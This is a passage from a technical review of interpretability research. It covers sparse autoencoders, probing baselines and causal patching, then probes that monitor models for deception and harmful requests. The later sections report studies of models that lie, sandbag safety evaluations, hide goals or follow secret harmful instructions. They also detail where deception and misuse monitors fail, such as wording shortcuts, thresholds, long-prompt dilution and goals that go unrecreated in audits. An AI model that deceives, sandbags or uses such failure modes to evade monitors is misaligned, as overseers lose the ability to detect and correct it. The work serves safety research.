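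They took 100 features from each SAE and had the language model Llama 3.1 70B describe them. They then showed it passages with some words marked and asked it to judge from the description whether those words had activated the feature. On the largest Pythia model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector scored close to chance, so the test can at least detect when a feature has no consistent meaning.

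The random networks scored well because their features were easy to describe. One responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity by how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy:

entropy = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

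Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average description score is weak evidence of learned concepts, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. An SAE can score well just by recognising individual words, which is much the same weakness that Hewitt and Liang's control task exposed in probes. The problem also depends on scale. Random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, and in 2023 Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers.

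SAE researchers had often relied on another measure, how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, since nobody knows the true features of a real language model. It reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance in the data. Results can be much better on other artificial data with the right settings. In an experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 known features when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4% when it could use 50. Researchers can't check which setting is right this way on a real model.

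### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Even without a list of true features, researchers can test whether SAEs help with a task that has known answers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing as the task. They expected SAE features to help because a classifier built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

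The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. For each task, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, picked the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and scored it on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the candidates. These probes read only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative training examples. Choosing on validation data matters because if they had trained probes on many SAEs and kept the one with the best test score, some would have looked best by luck.

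With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no average improvement when there were few training examples (as few as two) or when the classes were very unequal. When the researchers flipped some of the training labels, ordinary logistic regression did better than SAE probes on average.

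The remaining comparison used eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Ordinary probes again did better overall. The feature descriptions partly explain why. A probe meant to detect the phrase "living room" also relied on a feature for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model ranked most relevant of the eight raised AUROC on the altered data by 0.024.

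Kantamneni and colleagues had published more favourable results a few months earlier. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the post accompanying the paper, says they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and that the gains disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind had invested heavily in SAEs and released a large public set of them, Gemma Scope. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from its interpretability team reported trying to use SAEs to detect harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma-2-9B and tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different datasets. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the jailbreaks in the test set were absent from the training data. The team also made harmless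 requests look harmful, for example by asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous prompt.

Probes based on a few SAE features coped less well with the new prompts than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect even there. The team had expected the opposite, because linear probes can use every entry of the vector and so have more chances to learn something irrelevant. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, and they also worked on similar test prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

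The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes were also significantly worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent.

The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts were formatted differently, such as in whether they ended with brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before comparing the methods. This may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned the formatting. However, the team thought they might have found the problem without SAEs.

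The team decided to put less work into improving SAEs for the time being and to explore other directions. It based this decision on several projects, including those of other groups, and on known defects of SAEs, such as features that have no clear meaning when weakly active. It suspected that interpretability researchers had put too much effort into SAEs, though it did not call them useless.

Sam Marks, who had worked on circuits of SAE features, objected that probing is a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than one trained on everything. He also argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier isn't really an interpretability method. If probes are enough to detect harmful requests, that is evidence that the task doesn't need any interpretability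 method.

Marks thought a fairer test would use a person's understanding of the features. In earlier work, he and his colleagues took a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features that looked related to gender, without using any data that separated gender from profession. An ordinary probe for gender would have needed such data. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the example doesn't yet show that SAEs are necessary.

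Marks's objection makes poor probing results weaker evidence that an SAE's features are poor. But it doesn't explain why the SAE's reconstruction had lost relevant information, which is a defect regardless of the task.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

The comparisons so far test whether SAEs can detect something. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering, which tries to make a model write about a concept by adding a direction to its activations. It used two versions of Gemma-2 at two layers each, with 500 concepts for each model and layer taken from published descriptions of SAE features. The methods other than SAEs learned each concept from 144 short texts, half of which were about the concept and were written by a language model. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

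For steering, a language model gave each response separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. The table shows averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking the model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
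| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| The SAE feature that the description came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| The SAE feature that best fits the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

SAE features were poor at detecting even the concepts in their own descriptions, scoring 0.695. Using labelled texts to choose the features raised the score to 0.917, so much of the failure came from bad descriptions. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, which suggests that many of these concepts are easy to recognise from vocabulary. The test is therefore weaker evidence of how well any method detects abstract ideas.

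Linear probes repeated an old pattern by ranking among the best detectors but steering worse than SAEs, so a direction that reveals a concept does not necessarily produce it. Choosing an SAE feature for its detection accuracy didn't improve steering either. No method that worked on activations steered as well as a written prompt, but one that Wu and colleagues designed to learn detection and steering together scored 0.543, much closer than the others.

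Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated SAEs. When they selected and labelled features with their own supervised procedure, SAEs scored close to LoRA. The improvement shows that SAEs contain better steering directions than the original comparison used. But the procedure needs supervision, which gives up part of what made SAEs attractive, and LoRA itself had scored well below prompting.

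### The best case for sparse autoencoders

Lamsiyah and colleagues don't think the conflicting results support a single verdict. SAE probes looked good against ordinary probes that used only the last token, but less good once the ordinary probes could also use other tokens. Results also depend on small details of the task. In one study, editing SAE features raised the score on a sentiment task by 37 points with one prompt wording and by 3 points with another.

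The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned supervised probe if you already know what you want to detect. To control a model's output, it recommends trying directions taken directly from the activations before training an SAE. In a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, such directions scored 84.5 and SAE features scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers.

The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Belinkov criticised probing partly because a probe can only find a property that someone has already thought of and labelled. An SAE can suggest properties that nobody had listed, and researchers can use the same features to study many different questions. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard this as the most convincing reason to use one. The formatting differences that DeepMind's team noticed are a modest example.

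But SAEs used for discovery also need to be compared with simpler methods, and they have not always done better. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without SAEs could also reveal faults in datasets. Marks, who still defends SAEs, reported that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in an exercise where teams had to work out what was wrong with a model. He was content to treat an SAE as "fancy clustering" with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms, a much smaller claim than the original hope that SAEs would give a complete list of the concepts inside a model.

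### Dead salmons and random baselines

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general way to catch false explanations. Its opening demonstration uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, as some will by chance when many are tested. Correcting for the number of patterns tested should remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and that correction doesn't address the probe's result.

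The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis again on random copies of the network. If a researcher makes B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, if none of them matches the real network, and 10/101, or about 0.10, if nine do. If none matches, twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048. The test therefore needs only modest compute for methods like probing that don't require retraining the network.

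The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. When classifying the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still hold grammatical information that random layers also preserve, since the test measures only what training added.

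The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, which other researchers had used as evidence that language models contain a map of the world. The random copies of Pythia-160M kept the trained word vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model explained far more of the variation than the random ones. The model therefore builds up some geographical information across its layers, but a large part of the original score came from its word vectors.

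All three experiments test probes, so the paper's broader claim about SAEs and causal methods depends on work by others, including Heap and colleagues. A significant result also does not show that the model uses the property.

The paper acknowledges that random baselines are only a first step. It distinguishes errors caused by too little data from three other problems. Every permitted explanation may fit the network poorly, or several incompatible ones may fit equally well. Researchers may also have measured something different from what they claim, as when they report that information is decodable and conclude that the network computes it. The paper asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. It also asks them to report their uncertainty and, if several explanations fit, to include all of them. Exploratory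 work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, is exempt from these requirements.

### When several explanations fit

According to the paper, the deepest problem is that several explanations can be equally good. Interventions don't automatically solve this. The paper's example is a tiny network that copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so it always equals X.

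A common way to find a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a behaviour, is to switch off everything else and check whether the behaviour remains. Suppose units A and B each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off B leaves the output unchanged, which suggests that A is the circuit, but switching off A suggests the same of B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are the same size. To separate the explanations, a researcher has to set a unit to a value it would not otherwise have. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out an explanation that includes only A, which leaves the explanation that both units matter.

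Geiger and colleagues used this kind of swap in their interchange interventions, which are therefore more informative than switching units off. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which swaps would separate the rival explanations. Real networks also contain backup routes that take over when a researcher disables a component, so a component the network normally uses can appear unimportant.

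### Locating a fact and editing it

The best-known challenge to causal localisation concerns factual knowledge. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the subject of a factual prompt so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored activations one location at a time to see which ones recovered it. The results pointed to feed-forward modules in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues edited the weights there to change the facts the model stated.

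In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit by comparing how strongly each layer restored a fact with how well an edit to that layer overwrote it. Tracing gave essentially no guidance about which layer to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing had not located the fact.

The tracing measurements may still be correct despite this finding, since an edit can work by overriding information at a point the fact passes through, wherever the model stored it. But many people had treated successful edits as confirmation that tracing had found where the fact was stored, and the finding removes that support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws the same distinction more generally, between the effect of changing a component, which is well defined, and the further claim that a mechanism is located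 in that component.

### Patches that create a new route

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction within an activation, hoping to change a single property and nothing else. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues showed how such a patch can produce the expected answer by a route that the network does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that the chosen direction combines two parts of the activation, one that reflects the property but has no effect on the output and another that could affect the output but is normally inactive.

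An invented example with two entries shows the problem. The first entry is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, but later layers don't use it. The second entry is always 0 in normal use, although later layers would respond to it if it changed. The model computes the correct verb elsewhere. Its score for "are" minus its score for "is" equals −3 for a singular prompt and +3 for a plural one, and the second entry would add 6 times its value to this difference.

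| Run on the singular prompt | Activation | Score for "are" minus "is" |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (−1, 0) | −3 |
| Copy the whole activation from the plural prompt | (1, 0) | −3 |
| Copy only the part along the direction (1, 1) | (0, 1) | +3 |

The last patch moves the activation by (1, 1), which is the difference between the two prompts measured along that direction. It appears to recover the full effect of changing the subject's number. But copying the whole activation has no effect, because the network does not use this location to choose the verb. A researcher who tried only the partial patch would wrongly conclude that the network does use it. In this example, comparing the two patches reveals the mistake.

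A probe can't cause this error because it never changes the network. The intervention did change the output, so the direction would still be useful for controlling the model, but it doesn't explain what the model does without the intervention.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested new causal methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves, which made the results hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released that year, provides common tasks in two tracks. The first tests how well methods find the components and connections that produce a behaviour. The second tests how well they find where a model stores an intermediate variable, by translating its activations into features. In the second track, SAE features did no better than the unprocessed entries of the activation vector, and a supervised method did best.

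*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition based on MIB. Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track and achieved notable gains, partly by combining methods. One team submitted two methods to the other track and improved on earlier results with low-dimensional and nonlinear transformations of the activations.

Few teams took part, so the competition is weak evidence about which methods are best in general. The gains from nonlinear translations also call for caution, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* had questioned such flexible translations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites it for successful matches on random networks. A higher score on a shared benchmark is therefore weak evidence unless random networks score lower with the same tool.

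### How quickly researchers found the faults

Several of the faults in probing came back in the newer methods: good scores on random networks, comparisons with weak baselines, and results that depend on how flexible the tool is. The newer methods also have faults that probing did not. SAEs discard part of the activation before anyone looks at it, and they need a language model to guess what a feature means. Causal methods can push a network into behaviour that it would not normally show.

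The table gives rough dates for how long each method was in circulation before researchers published a demanding test of it.

| Method | Early influential work | Demanding test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 2015–2016 | Untrained networks in 2018, control tasks in 2019 | 2 to 4 years |
| Activation patching in language models | 2020 | Studies of how the results depend on experimental choices, 2023 | About 3 years |
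| Causal tracing of facts | 2022 | Comparison with editing, 2023 | About 1 year |
| Patching along learned directions | 2023 | Makelov and colleagues' counterexample, 2023 | Less than 1 year |
| SAEs in language models | 2023 | Random networks and strong baselines, early 2025 | About 1.5 years |

The delays seem to have become shorter, but there are only five of them, and the starting dates are debatable. SAEs, for example, became popular gradually. The first users of these methods also ran controls. Adi and colleagues tested in 2016 what their probes could do without the sentence vector, and Bricken and colleagues included random networks in their 2023 SAE study. Both checks were sound but used small models, and later tests had less reassuring results partly because they covered larger models or more tasks.

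Probes helped speed up the testing of SAEs. A linear probe takes little compute to train and is well understood, so Kantamneni and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and DeepMind's team could all use one as a baseline within about two months of each other. Early probing researchers had no comparable method for reading activations to use as a baseline.

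## Probes that detect deception and misuse

When Google DeepMind compared ordinary linear probes with sparse autoencoders, the probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly. Google and Anthropic have since built probes into the systems that guard their models. Unlike linguistic probes, these only have to classify new inputs correctly, whether or not the model uses the information they detect. But a probe that relies on the wrong feature will fail once the inputs change.

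### From true statements to strategic deception

Research on these probes began with true and false statements. In 2022 Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true from false without using any labels. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark trained probes on labelled statements about simple matters, such as where cities are and what Spanish words mean in English. Some early probes generalised badly. According to Natarajan and colleagues, truth probes from another 2023 study misclassified negated versions of the statements they were trained on, so they can't have been detecting truth alone.

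Because a statement can be false without being a lie, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried to detect the intention to deceive. They paired each factual statement with two instructions and presented the statement as the model's response to both. One instruction told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a deceptive person. They then trained a logistic regression to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so that the probe might be trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that made the statement true or false. This kept the probe from succeeding just by detecting whether the statement was true.

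Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on more realistic deception, including a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a mistake in the released code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

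### Lies and instructions

In these training data, the deceptive examples always follow an instruction to deceive, so a probe could learn to detect the instruction, or some sign that the model is behaving unusually, instead of deception.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with 15 characters who hold false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They asked three models factual questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then in character, and tested whether probes could separate the correct answers from the false ones. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even when it suited the character. Someone who thinks that an actor isn't lying would label the answers differently.

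In the first version of the test, the prompt alone reveals the label, because only the false answers follow a character's prompt. In the second version, the researchers placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt. They also built tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers compared are "(13)" and "[11]", so only the false answer uses the requested brackets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

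| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-played scenes with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The model's replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
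| True and false statements, plus questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first row shows a version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, which did well when the prompts differed but slightly worse than chance when they were the same. In the last column, all the older probes tended to rate the false but obedient answer as more truthful. Most were trained on data in which honest answers were also the ones expected of the model.

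von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row on examples that separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained none of the characters. There are probably other confounding features that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all the tests that set truth against another feature, but scored 0.171 when the answers shared a character's prompt.

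Jayabahu reduced the problem to a game. A prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Secret number | Listener | Truth | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies therefore gets exactly the same labels whichever of the two the researcher wants to measure. For rivals they are always opposites, so

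AUROC for truth = 1 − AUROC for the prescribed answer

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on rivals, so it ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of listener scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't mean that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

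The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also contains the secret, and the probe may be detecting only a copy of it. The result still shows that a score below chance doesn't mean the truth is missing from the activations. Jayabahu mentions low scores in other studies, including one by Natarajan and colleagues, but does not show that they have the same cause.

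Comparisons between prompts or models carry a similar risk. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B. When he trained a new probe for each version, using only allies, the AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. They ranged from 0.875 to 1.000 with one fixed probe, so most of the apparent difference between the prompts came from retraining the probe.

### Different kinds of deception

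Even with better labels, one probe may not detect every kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They then tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses from Gemma 2 9B.

Probes trained with the original honest and deceptive instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, raised the mean to 0.721, and choosing the best instructions for each test set raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on a test set where models lie under pressure about facts they know. On that set, the original probe scored 0.374, and one trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

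The 0.797 is too high an estimate of real performance because the researchers chose each probe by its results on the test set. In their experiments on artificial data, matched probes often beat the original when the kind of deception was known in advance, but in deployment nobody may know which kind to expect.

When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on different parts of the same dataset, its AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. The information was therefore available, and the difficulty is finding one direction that works for all ten.

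Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading sets and 0.606 on a sandbagging set. They then split the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the first 100. They added these one at a time, checking whether the result improved, and found that 8 to 15 were enough. With that subset, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

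This search used labels from the test data, which a monitor for a new kind of deception would not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each component from the training examples that activated it most and least, and to rate how well it would generalise. Keeping the 19 top-rated components gave AUROCs of 0.881 and 0.662 on the same two sets, achieving 78% and 25% of the possible improvement respectively. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, so a probe's weights are a poor guide to which components will generalise.

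### Models trained to lie

Most of these tests use prompts to make a model lie, but people who worry about misaligned AI are more concerned about lies that a model learns in training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide specific beliefs. One model assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French. If asked, it denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only the responses in which the model's written reasoning gave a clear sign of the hidden belief.

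They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. For the type of probe used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, it fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. For a probe on the model's reply to "Did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. That probe could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations was in the wrong place.

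A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82. This is partly because the researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the lie.

Cooney and colleagues also question the labels in earlier tests of this kind. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may just repeat the phrase. In either case it would not be lying, and a probe that classified it as honest would be right. They examined seven existing families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

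### Training on many kinds of falsehood

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results by using far larger and more varied training data. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. In many of them, an assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely and then answers a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?". The label is therefore clear from the transcript alone, without inferring the model's intentions.

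They trained several kinds of probe, from linear ones to a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens. To check an AI agent, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each of its actions. The score was the difference between the probe's outputs for the inserted replies "Yes" and "No".

On SHADE-Arena, where agents receive a secret instruction to do something harmful alongside their normal task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987. The best language model that monitored the agents' actions without access to their reasoning scored 0.977. Performance was still improving with more training data when the data ran out.

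The probes also worked on models with hidden goals, including the seven kinds that Cooney and colleagues built. On five of eight models, AUROCs ranged from 0.904 to 0.997. They were 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that secretly does badly at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this last model may not believe it has a hidden goal until it sees an example of its own behaviour. Adding such an example raised the AUROC to 0.93. Their explanation may be right, but a probe is hard to prove wrong if its failures can be explained by saying the model lacked the belief.

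The models' own answers did about as well as the transformer probe on this test. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model would admit to lying and that it would deny it. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Much of the probe's success on hidden goals may therefore come from asking the model a direct question.

Another of their models promoted a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers but not to free users. In conversations with enterprise customers, the probe separated the model's false denials from honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). With free users, the probe flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal. An audit could therefore miss a hidden goal if it never recreates the circumstances in which the model pursues that goal.

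### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in training and testing. Natarajan and colleagues used about 200 facts per dataset, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used more than 160,000 transcripts covering many ways of saying something false. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked a question after every action, which may bring out information that is hard to read from the action itself.

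Model size matters too. The two studies that found poor transfer between kinds of deception worked mainly with models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. In *Telling FIBS*, every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family than on the larger ones. Cooney and colleagues compared 31 models and found that detectors of prompted lies did better on the more capable ones.

The use of more complex probes explains less of the improvement. On the larger models in *Telling FIBS*, linear probes usually scored within 0.05 of other probes. The exception was Kimi K3, where linear probes scored 0.89 and the best probes scored 0.98. No study varied the data, question, model and probe separately across all these tests, so how much each contributed is unknown.

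The studies also define success differently. A probe can reliably score lies higher than honest statements and still perform badly at a threshold chosen on other data. Performance at a threshold matters because a monitor has to use one, and Cooney and colleagues' results show how far it can differ from ranking performance.

### Harmful requests and surface patterns

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for harmful requests can rely almost entirely on wording, even though detecting such requests looks easier than detecting lies because the evidence is in the user's message. They trained each probe to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one of harmless prompts. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

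Performance fell sharply on other collections. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 0.4% of the harmful prompts in one new collection but 5.4% of the harmless prompts in another. Because it flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, lowering the threshold would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by removing the harm from harmful prompts while keeping their phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these altered prompts as harmful, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. When the researchers also rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". On the original collections, a simple classifier that counts words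 and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, with accuracy above 95% in most cases.

Linguistic probes had the same weakness. Conneau and colleagues' tense probe, for example, could succeed without finding the main verb. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested for this kind of problem with nonsense sentences, much as Wang and colleagues did with their prompt about bread. Selectivity would not reveal the problem in either case, because a probe that is bad at memorising random labels can still learn a real but unintended pattern. A shortcut in a linguistic probe leads to a mistaken claim about what the model represents, but a monitor that relies on one will miss harmful requests as soon as their wording changes.

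Wang and colleagues conclude that this fault is inherent in probing. Their experiments don't support so broad a claim, because they trained each probe on only two collections of prompts, which differed in style as well as in harm. The models themselves classified the same kinds of prompt correctly at least 96% of the time when asked, so the relevant information was available to them. DeepMind's team had removed differences in formatting from its training data, and its linear probes worked well even on new kinds of prompt, so better training data may fix much of the problem.

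### When harmful requests are rare

A monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a probe that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

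Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged requests are harmful, or 0.89%. In general, if a share r of requests is harmful,

share of flagged requests that are harmful = r × detection rate / (r × detection rate + (1 − r) × false-alarm rate)

Raising the detection rate to 100% would still leave the share of flags that are correct under 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 47%.

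The problem is worse for agents that take many steps. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, a harmless 50-step task has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives are a likely obstacle to using their probes in practice.

One remedy is to send flagged requests to a second classifier that uses more compute, instead of refusing them. If that classifier also catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to the probe's, it will flag 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones. The harmful share of flagged requests rises from 0.89% to about 45%, and the second classifier processes only about 1% of the traffic. The benefit is smaller if both tend to flag the same harmless requests.

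### The Gemini probes

The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested on cyberattack requests gives every token a linear score and averages the scores. Averaging fails on long prompts because harmless text dilutes the harmful part. In an invented example, a 10,000-token prompt contains 100 harmful tokens that score 5 each and 9,900 harmless tokens that score −1 each. The average is (100 × 5 − 9,900 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.94, so the probe does not flag the prompt.

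Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution. But a longer harmless prompt is more likely to contain a token that scores high by accident. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise for further tests. It takes a weighted average within every run of 10 consecutive tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens, and uses the highest of these averages. In the invented example, that gives 5.

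The table shows error rates in per cent on test prompts that differ from the training data. The long prompts from ordinary coding work averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Method | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
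| Linear, average over tokens | 1.05 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 |
| Highest token score, from a probe trained with attention | 1.88 | 17.5 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Chosen design | 0.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 0.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 |

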